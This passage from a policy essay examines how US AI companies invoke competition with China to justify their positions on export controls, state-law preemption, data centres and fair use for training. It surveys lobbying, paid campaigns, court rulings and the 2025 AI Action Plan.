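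Americans don't agree that American models share their values, either. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. The study measured perceived slant, not accuracy, but it makes "American values" hard to identify in a model. It is much easier to test whether a model will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and American models do have an advantage there.

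Any advantage a country gains from building its values into an open-weight model lasts only until someone retrains the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions that the original avoided. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 subjects that Beijing censors, collected 40,000 user prompts about them and trained the model on factual answers. It reported that the new version answered freely and reasoned as well as the original.

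Can Rager and colleagues later tested a smaller version of R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). They found it free of censorship at full precision, but some of the refusals came back when they compressed the model to save memory. They also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's answers, and it gave memorised replies in line with the Chinese government's positions. The American open-weight model had picked up Chinese censorship through retraining, the same method Perplexity had used to remove most of it from R1.

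Most users never retrain a model to change its political answers, so the developer's choices still matter when people ask about history or government. If a school builds a history tutor on an unmodified Chinese model, the tutor may give pupils evasive answers about Tiananmen, and an American model would probably serve them better. The difference hardly matters to a company that uses the same model to sort invoices.

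## The charge that the China argument serves the companies that make it

Chip controls, preemption, data centres abroad and open weights are different policies, but the companies that press hardest for each would usually gain from it. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Anthropic sells no chips, and controls on them weaken its Chinese competitors. Critics conclude that the companies first decide what they want and then cite China to justify it.

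The fullest version of the charge is in *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. In an article for Transformer that draws heavily on the paper, Liu collects advertisements, congressional testimony, government contracts, appointments and donations, and interviews specialists on China. The table lists the main actors, what each wanted and how each might benefit.

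| Who used the argument | What they wanted | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, from 2018 | Room to innovate in areas such as face recognition | Fewer limits on its products |
| Palantir and Scale AI, which supply the military | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI | Contracts of up to $10 billion for Palantir, and a $249 million deal for Scale AI in 2022 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | A trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy | Returns for his hedge fund, which holds over $1.5 billion, mainly in energy, chips and data centres |
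| Anthropic | Tighter export controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls | Sales to China |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | The defeat of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 | Lighter rules for the companies it invests in |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, freedom to train on copyrighted works | Lower costs and more customers |

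Liu also describes close ties between these companies and the Trump White House. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser there, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Liu of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

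*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information, and a stake in competitive policies, exaggerated a foreign threat. The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a familiar example. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, estimated that the Soviet Union had far more of them than it did. Officials have reason to listen to AI labs about what their own models can do, because the labs know more about this than outsiders, but the labs have no similar advantage in knowing what the Chinese government intends.

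But Liu's evidence doesn't show whether the companies believe the argument. Companies nearly always lobby for things that would benefit them, so we would expect their arguments to match their interests either way. Google's case for preemption hardly mentioned China, which supports the critics but doesn't make OpenAI's use of the argument dishonest.

Transformer has interests of its own. Liu discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with close links to Anthropic, and names the foundation as one of the organisations that seem to have shaped Biden's chip policy.

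### Antitrust and privacy

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, made much the same charge before most people had heard of frontier labs. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) covers policy on antitrust, privacy and government support for industry.

In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, answered calls to break up American technology companies by saying that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones. Two years later, when the House was considering several bills to restrain the largest companies, CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that they endangered national security. CCIA objected that one bill could force American companies to share data with foreign entities, and that another would restrict their mergers but not those of foreign rivals. Former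 senior defence officials then made similar points in a letter. According to AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.

A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument about privacy in 2022, warning that a federal privacy law Congress was considering could make American companies less competitive while they were racing China. AI Now answers that China was adding its own data-protection rules and had moved against Alibaba and Tencent for anti-competitive behaviour. This weakens the idea that Chinese companies are free from regulation. It doesn't quite refute Sandberg, because Beijing acted after she spoke, and fining a company is not the same as breaking it up.

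In its discussion of industrial policy, AI Now describes a warning by Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI that the concentration of AI in a few large firms threatened American competitiveness. One remedy was a national research resource that would give universities and small companies access to data and computing power. But AI Now expected the government to rent most of that computing power from the same large firms. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its executive director moved to a privately funded successor with the same aims.

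This history is the critics' best evidence. The bills dealt with mergers, personal data and market power, and the industry cited China in opposing all of them. A company that gives the same reason against every rule probably has other reasons too. Some of the claims still deserved an answer on their merits. The claim that a bill would hand data to foreign companies, for example, has to be checked against the bill's text, regardless of who funds the signatories.

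AI Now Institute (2025) says that companies had mostly used the race to resist regulation but have since begun using it to win subsidies, investment and government contracts as well. It calls this change "AI arms race 2.0". AI Now concedes that the argument has become a "double-edged sword" for the industry, since Nvidia and Oracle have lost customers because of export controls. This makes it unlikely that the companies designed the argument together for their common benefit, because they would hardly have chosen a version that shut the leading chip designer out of a huge market.

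### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for the argument in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped statements from the testimony by theme and found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building a technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

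Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia, told senators not to copy China's "state-driven" regulation and contrasted it with America's "market-driven" tradition. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, asked the senators to weigh security against preserving the American lead. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Chinese Communist Party's values and wanted AI to strengthen open societies and democracy.

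Leach writes that industry witnesses laid out this view and senators then took it up, but the examples don't show that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. In the passages Leach quotes from company witnesses at the first hearing, Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM talk about protecting innovation and small companies and do not mention China. Coons may well have held his view before any of them testified, since Schmidt's commission had been warning Congress about China in 2021.

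The study also gives representative quotations without counting how often each belief came up, so a reader can't tell whether China was a main theme of the hearings or an occasional one. It classifies witnesses broadly, listing Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two academics who often criticise the labs, partly under the technology industry. The study does show that both witnesses and senators shared the framing, which makes it harder to say who persuaded whom.

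### Paid campaigns

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that in 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance.

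OpenAI also opposed SB 1047. AI Now Institute points out that Altman had told the Senate fifteen months earlier that regulation was "essential". The reversal is less complete than it sounds, because a company can consistently want federal rules and oppose a state's. Anthropic first opposed the bill but later wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, so a lab could fear China without fighting the bill.

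Meta's American Edge Project ran its advertisements the following year. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Meta also set up two super PACs of its own, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. (A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates.)

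The largest of the new committees is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with $100 million. Fortune (2025) named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz as its backers, and reported that it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Brockman and his wife gave their own money, not OpenAI's. In November, Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

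Before the Texas primary in March 2026, a branch of the network ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" and never mentioned AI. The sponsors evidently thought that a message about China would appeal to voters more than one about AI.

Build American AI, the network's advocacy arm, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It promotes a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to give their contact details and help the industry "beat China". That is about a dollar a name. The people on the list are mostly real, but clicking on an advertisement is little evidence of how strongly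 they feel.

Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos casting China as a technological threat. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, describes campaigns with different messages. Philip Dowdell followed the tracking links in posts on X and concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to share articles on AI through a marketing firm called Urban Legend. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns defended the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke".

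The tracking links are good evidence that the marketing firm organised the posts. They are weaker evidence of who paid, and Nvidia did not necessarily pay for the posts that help it. Urban Legend also works for clients with conflicting aims, so the mixed messages don't show that any one sponsor is hypocritical. They do show that advertising accounts for some of the apparent public enthusiasm for every side of the China question.

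Critics of the industry also have financial backers. Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter federal rules and presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech", had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, by the time of Transformer's report.

### The accusation that China is behind opposition to data centres

By 2026 many Americans were fighting plans to build data centres near their homes, mostly over electricity, water and noise. Some of the industry's allies blamed China for the opposition. In the spring Kelly wrote that Beijing was "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". His evidence was an article about Chinese state media reports on the energy costs of American data centres. He also said that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had invited two Chinese scholars to a panel on the dangers of AI, was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign by calling for regulation. The experts Capelouto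 consulted thought it far-fetched that China was driving the opposition. Samm Sacks said that Chinese state media usually exploit arguments Americans are already having.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), published on 10 June, provided better evidence of Chinese activity. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, in an operation it called "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese, asking for posts in English and Chinese in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The posts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills. A second group of accounts produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy.

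The report is good evidence that somebody in China tried to influence the debate covertly, but not that the attempt worked. According to Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026), OpenAI found no sign that the data-centre posts had spread much beyond the operation's own network or changed opinion. The report also does not settle whether the posts were wrong about electricity bills, which real news reports had covered. OpenAI's own summary, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, calls the argument over data centres "a legitimate debate".

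OpenAI is one of the largest customers for new data centres, and only OpenAI can see the accounts' prompts, so outsiders have to take much of its report on trust. But its finding that the operation reached few people goes against its interest, which makes the report more credible. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, drew a stronger conclusion from the report and accused the CCP of working to divide Americans over data centres, according to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates*. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the report to encourage more claims of foreign meddling.

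Opposition to data centres kept growing. In a national survey cited by Novaknown, 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area in March, and 61% did when the pollsters asked again, starting six days after OpenAI published its findings. A handful of banned accounts with almost no audience can't explain a 12-point rise. Build American AI responded with a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

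Food and Water Watch, an environmental group that opposes the data centres, calls the race a "convenient lie" in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China*. It objects that companies can dismiss any question about water or electricity prices as helping China. Kelly's attack on Sanders did this. Residents worried about their bills have the same reason to worry whether or not someone in China has posted about the issue.

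### Telling conviction from convenience

One reply to the critics is that people can sincerely believe an argument that benefits them. Liu accepts that some advocates are sincere. Amodei may think that chip controls will prevent a catastrophe and also know that they hold back Anthropic's rivals. Finding a commercial interest therefore can't show whether an advocate is sincere, because there is always one to find. Several other kinds of evidence are more useful.

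One piece of evidence for the charge is the order of events. If a company wanted a policy before it mentioned China, China was not the original reason. Platformer found that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify requests they had already made. Zuckerberg's record is worse, because he was courting Beijing shortly before he began warning Congress about Chinese competitors. But the order of events can't prove bad faith, because a company may discover a second, honest reason for something it already wanted.

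A company's willingness to act against its commercial interests is a better guide to whether it believes the China argument. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, which lost it paying customers. The rule also benefits Anthropic, because it makes distillation harder and may earn goodwill in Washington, but a company that only wanted to sound tough on China could have kept selling. Amodei has also attacked Nvidia's sales to China, even though Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic. His support for chip controls is a weaker sign of conviction, because Anthropic buys chips and would face less competition for them if China bought fewer.

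Few of the other companies take positions that require them to give something up. Nvidia would give up nothing under the policy it argues for. Meta supports export controls on chips, which it doesn't sell, but objects to controls on open models, which it publishes. OpenAI did give away gpt-oss, but it kept its best models closed.

It also matters whether a company says the same thing to everyone. OpenAI stressed China to the Trump White House and later left it out of its public policy page, which suggests it chose the argument for its audience. Amodei's leaked message about Gulf money suggests he did not tailor his argument in this way, because he opposed large training clusters there even when writing to his own staff. Internal messages are the best evidence of belief that outsiders are likely to get, although executives know they can leak.

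When DeepSeek released R1, each company took the news as support for what it was already asking for. Amodei concluded that export controls mattered more, Meta that America needed open models, and OpenAI that America needed lighter rules and fair use. The companies could make themselves more believable by saying in advance which facts would lead them to drop a request. For instance, if Beijing keeps steering its companies away from Nvidia's chips, an advocate who cared mainly about keeping China dependent on those chips would have less reason to press for the sales, while a company that cared mainly about revenue would press just as hard.

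Anthropic and Nvidia lobby against each other, and so do the groups that Brockman and Anthropic fund. People sometimes cite these disagreements as proof that the companies are sincere. The disagreements rule out a single industry plot, but each company could still be acting in its own interest, since their positions differ in roughly the way their businesses do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who thinks the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. If so, each company has a reason to want fewer delays even if China is far behind, and competition with China is the most respectable reason it can give.

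A company's financial interest in a policy doesn't settle whether a government should adopt it. Faster approval of power lines could be a good idea even if OpenAI wants it only for the money, and officials can check the case for it themselves. A company's motives matter more when nobody else can check its claims. Intelligence agencies could investigate Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project, but officials usually have to rely on a lab's word when it claims that its next model will decide the balance of power with China.

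## Copyright and fair use as a national-security question

Judges, as well as officials, have heard the China argument, because authors, publishers and artists have sued most of the leading American labs for copying their works to train models. The labs' main defence is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted works without permission or payment.

In OpenAI's March 2025 paper, Lehane tied the fair use defence to competition with China. He argued that models improve with more data and that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted works regardless of other countries' laws. If American companies lost fair use while Chinese developers kept their access, he argued, "the race for AI is effectively over" and America would have lost. He called the Chinese advantage "copyright arbitrage". He wanted the government to discourage other countries from imposing their copyright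 rules on American labs, check whether those countries were restricting access to data, release more of its own data, and give its view in lawsuits.

The other companies made less dramatic arguments about copyright. Meta wanted the president to settle the copyright question by executive order, but the warnings about China that Platformer quotes from its submission concern open models. According to Tech Edition (2025), Google complained about copyright, privacy and patent rules together but did not link copyright to China. AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warned that restrictions on training would mean "relinquishing leadership in AI to other nations". It named China once, as a country considering looser copyright law.

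### Copyright law in China and elsewhere

Chinese law formally limits how AI developers can use copyrighted work. Rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require them to train on lawfully sourced data and not to infringe intellectual property rights. Chinese courts have also held AI companies liable. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its image generator had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Later that year, courts in Hangzhou held a platform partly responsible for Ultraman models that its users had trained and shared. But in both cases liability rested on the images produced, and the Hangzhou judges favoured leniency towards training itself.

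In practice, Chinese labs seem to use copyrighted works even more freely. In a 2024 paper on a model that interprets images, DeepSeek said it had used about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Lehane is therefore probably right that Chinese labs will keep using copyrighted works. But this gave them no advantage at the time, because Anthropic and Meta had also downloaded pirated books.

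An American ruling could create such an advantage because US copyright law generally covers only copying done in the United States. If OpenAI lost, DeepSeek could still copy books in China. American labs might also move their training to Japan or Singapore, whose laws AI Progress praised as favourable to developers.

Governments can partly close this gap by regulating what companies sell. Constantin (2026) points out in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* that the EU drafted its AI Act to hold companies that sell models there to EU copyright standards, wherever they did the training. Congress could impose a similar condition on Chinese models sold in America. Rights holders can also sue over what a model produces, as Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery did in California in September 2025 over the Chinese company MiniMax's video generator. Neither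 remedy would stop the Chinese army from using a model trained on pirated books, which is the case that matters most for national security.

### The price of losing fair use

The weakest part of Lehane's argument is the claim that losing fair use would mean losing the AI race. Without fair use, labs could still train on copyrighted works if they paid for them. Platformer called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its labs had to license data.

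Even if labs had to do without some of the works, Lehane's own rule of thumb about resources and intelligence suggests a limited loss. The rule is logarithmic, so halving the data lowers a model's ability by one step, and American labs can make up some of that with their large advantage in computing power. The real loss would probably be larger, because books and journalism are better than most text on the web. In 2025 a group of mostly academic researchers used only public-domain and openly licensed text to train small models that roughly matched Meta's 2023 Llama 2 model of the same size. A frontier lab would not want to fall that far behind, but it would have far more money to spend on licences than the academics did.

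Anthropic's settlement with authors gives some idea of what licensing books might cost. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion for having downloaded pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million titles. The settlement won approval in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). The sum is 5% of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February 2026. At the same price per title, 5 million books would cost a lab $15 billion. Four American companies planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, so any of them could afford it. The comparison is rough because the settlement resolved a piracy claim and did not give Anthropic a licence for future training.

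AI Progress objected that a compulsory licensing scheme would have to distribute royalties for billions of works, some of them anonymous or unclaimed. Finding the owners of these works may be harder than paying them. That is a good reason not to make labs negotiate with every blogger, but it does little to justify excusing them from paying newspapers and large publishers, which are easy to find and already sell licences.

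The federal government has since made a more cautious version of Lehane's claim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in the litigation between OpenAI and the New York Times, says that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage to rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property. It leaves open whether paid licensing would threaten the industry's existence and takes no position on whether licensing is feasible. It also warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to pay, which would leave them with an oligopoly. The settlement figures support that warning, but it concerns competition among American companies, not with China.

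### National security and the four factors

American judges decide fair use case by case. The Copyright Act tells them to consider at least four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new instead of replacing the original;
- the nature of the work, since copyright protects a novel more strongly than a list of facts;
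- how much of the work the user took;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together and usually give most weight to purpose and market effect. AI training is commercial and copies whole works, which counts against the labs. But its purpose is to build a system that can write emails or translate, not to give people another copy of the works, so the labs say it is highly transformative. Most of the dispute is therefore about market effect.

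The list is not exhaustive, so courts might be able to consider national security even though it is not listed. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges weighing market effects may also consider the public benefits of the copying. A stronger military could count as a public benefit. However, the Court also asked whether the benefits were related to copyright's concern for creative expression, and military strength is not. The U.S. Department of Justice tried to connect the two by arguing that creative benefits often overlap with security ones, since a model can help officials analyse facts reported in the Times. Otherwise, its lawyers discussed national security mostly in their opening pages, which explained the government's interest in the case, and hardly mentioned it in the legal analysis.

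The argument would also justify too much copying. If helping the country compete made copying fair, a company designing fighter aircraft could copy engineering software without paying for it. American law already has a procedure for works the government needs. The government can authorise a contractor to use them, and the owner can then claim compensation from the government but cannot stop the use. So even when the national interest justifies using a work without permission, the owner is ordinarily entitled to payment. The Justice Department's lawyers said in a footnote that they were not claiming this procedure applied to OpenAI's training.

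### How judges have ruled

The first American decision on fair use in AI training went against the developer, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search tool. The material included headnotes, short summaries of points of law written by Westlaw's editors. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that this was not fair use.

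On appeal, Ross made a national-security argument, telling the Third Circuit Court of Appeals that Bibas's decision "risks ending the American lead in AI development", in a brief quoted by Law360. In March 2026 it wrote to the judges again, citing Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department as confirmation that fair use for training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). In September it pointed them to the Justice Department's statement. The court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026 and said that the dispute came down to an "ordinary copyright case", as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reported. The case was a weak test of the national-security argument, because few people would think that America's lead over China depended on a legal search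 engine.

Mills takes the decision to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad. The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, though lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for treating the headnotes as protected by copyright at all. Ross reportedly plans to take the case to the Supreme Court.

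Two federal judges in California had meanwhile sided with the labs on training. In June 2025 William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, calling it "transformative—spectacularly so". But he also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. That part of the ruling led to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

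Two days later Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they had offered no evidence of harm to their market, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). He thought better-prepared authors would often win, because a model trained on books can help people produce huge numbers of competing ones, which could hurt sales even if no new book resembled an old one. He called the idea that defeats in court would stop AI development "ridiculous". He wrote that if the works were as necessary as the companies said, the companies would find a way to pay for them. This is almost a direct answer to Lehane's claim about the race, though Chhabria was not discussing China. Neither he nor Alsup based his ruling on competition with China.

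Lee (2025), a law professor, used China to support a more modest conclusion. He told the Senate that Beijing's 2030 goal and America's own AI ambitions were reasons for caution, and that judges should decide no more than each case required. By that standard, neither Alsup's comments on pirated books nor Chhabria's on a flood of new books were necessary. National security is a better reason for judges to move slowly than for the labs to win, because a mistake in either side's favour could do harm.

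### What officials have argued

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, reported that some AI training would qualify as fair use and some would not. It expected commercial use of large collections of works to often fall outside fair use if the results competed with those works, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally. The office considered American leadership in AI and concluded that supporting the technology and creative industries together would best advance it. President Trump fired the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the same month. She sued, and the case was still pending in September 2026, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*.

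The AI Action Plan left copyright out, and the government did not intervene directly in the training cases until the Justice Department's statement, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The statement, filed in a case against Lehane's own company, OpenAI, does what he had asked the government to do nearly 18 months earlier. It refers only to "foreign adversaries" and doesn't name China. Stanley Woodward, the first signatory listed, used the same phrase on social media, where he said a "plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law" threatened to put the country at a disadvantage (Waldvogel, 2026, *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*).

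Most of the statement is ordinary copyright argument. The department's lawyers treat training and the answers a model gives as separate uses, and argue that training alone shows nothing to the public and so does not replace any work. They compare it to the young Joan Didion typing out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. On Chhabria's reasoning, they say, she would have owed Hemingway money each time she published. But Didion could write only a limited number of books, and Chhabria was worried about how many a model could produce. The copyright scholar Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, thinks the department "mostly gets it right", which suggests that the labs have a respectable case without the national-security argument.

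The statement does not bind the court. Fischer and Flynn report that it surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The case was still undecided in November, when CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) called it the most important chance yet to resolve the question.

### The creative industries' reply

Rights holders also appeal to American strength. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the White House in March 2025 that copyright had "helped America flourish" and that AI companies should negotiate licences "just as every other industry does", according to Platformer. They wrote that their industry supported more than 2.3 million American jobs and was a foundation of the country's democratic influence abroad. The claim about influence resembles OpenAI's soft-power argument for open-weight models. Like the labs, the signatories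 stood to gain from the policy they supported.

In court, rights holders make narrower arguments. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, argued in the OpenAI litigation that a working market for training licences already exists, so unpaid training deprives owners of income. It also argued that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against a developer. Existing licences are good evidence that some works have a price, but they don't prove that labs owe it. A company may buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit or reach paywalled material, even if the law would have let it train for free.

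### Copying books and copying models

Critics also accuse the labs of inconsistency because OpenAI and Anthropic train on other people's work without permission but object when Chinese companies distil their models. Lehane's paper is open to this criticism, since he wrote that the CCP treats violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", and a few pages later asked the government to protect OpenAI's use of works whose owners had not agreed to it.

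The labs answer that distillation is different from training on copyrighted work. Their terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model, and they say Chinese companies use false accounts to get around these limits. They also say that a distiller wants a cheaper copy of the model's abilities, while a lab that trains on a novel is not trying to reproduce it.

The argument about broken terms does not clearly distinguish distillation from the labs' own training on copyrighted work, since many websites also forbid automated copying and Anthropic took millions of books from pirate libraries. The argument about purpose is better, because a distilled model can replace the original and take its customers. But the Times says that ChatGPT does the same to its journalism, and Ross lost after copying from a database to train a competitor to it. The labs' argument is therefore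 stronger against a novelist whose readers still buy the novel than against a newspaper whose readers now ask a chatbot for the news.

The Justice Department's reasoning also creates a problem for them. If learning patterns from text is transformative, and answers that copy no protected wording do no relevant harm, copyright law would seem to allow a Chinese lab to train on Claude's answers. Anthropic would then have to rely on its contract with the user or on security law. Meta is more consistent, because Zuckerberg asked for looser rules on both training data and distillation in his August 2026 manifesto.

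## How much of what the labs asked for US policy adopted in 2025

The Trump administration responded to the labs' March requests, along with thousands of others, on 23 July 2025 with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan, which has "Winning the Race" on its cover, recommends what federal agencies should do about innovation at home, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. It has no force of law, as IAPP points out, but Trump signed three executive orders with it that bind agencies. One dealt with data-centre permits, another with AI exports, and the third told agencies not to buy "woke" AI. He signed another order, on state AI laws, in December.

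The table compares the companies' main requests with the plan, the orders, and what the government had done by the end of 2025.

| Request | Who asked | Action Plan and executive orders | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon | Plan: less AI funding for states with burdensome rules. December order: lawsuits against states, and a draft federal law | State laws still in force |
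| Treat AI training as fair use | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Plan: nothing. December order: a national framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected" | Left to the courts |
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Plan and July order: fewer environmental reviews, and federal land to build on | Four federal sites chosen |
| More government use of AI | The same six | Plan: frontier models for every federal employee who could benefit | ChatGPT and Claude on offer to agencies for $1 |
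| Promote American AI abroad | OpenAI; Meta, for open models | Plan and July order: sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software | Export programme launched, with industry advising on its design |
| Support open-weight models | Meta | Plan: "a supportive environment for open models" | No restrictions on publishing weights |
| Fewer limits on chips for friendly countries | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Plan: nothing on the worldwide rule | Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May |
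| Tighter limits on chips for China | Anthropic | Plan: better enforcement, and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines | H20 sales allowed in July; H200 sales agreed in December |
| Government testing for security risks | Anthropic, Amazon; OpenAI and Google, if voluntary | Plan: tests in partnership with developers | Testing still voluntary |
| Stronger security at the labs | Anthropic | Plan: agencies should help developers protect their models | No binding standard for labs |

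By this rough count, the companies that asked got most of what they wanted on five of the ten requests and part of it on three. The plan left out copyright, and the government did the opposite of what Anthropic wanted on chips for China. Anthropic did worst overall. It asked for more government involvement than its rivals did, and the government mostly agreed to help the labs without requiring anything of them.

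### State laws

The fight over preemption began in Congress in May 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Google and Meta supported preemption that year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025). OpenAI did too, but Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Not all 99 senators opposed the moratorium, since even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was bound to fail. But many of the senators who did oppose it also believed that America was racing China, so that belief alone was not enough to win their votes for preemption.

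In the plan three weeks later, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also wrote that the federal government should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws". Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper, describes the funding provision as preemption in practice. That goes too far, because a state could keep its law and give up the money. IAPP found it unclear whether the provision would affect any existing programme.

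Republicans in Congress sought support for preemption again in November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A moratorium failed in Congress shortly before Trump acted on his own (Arroyo 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). On 11 December he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House 2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary 90 days to identify the "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose part of their federal broadband money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

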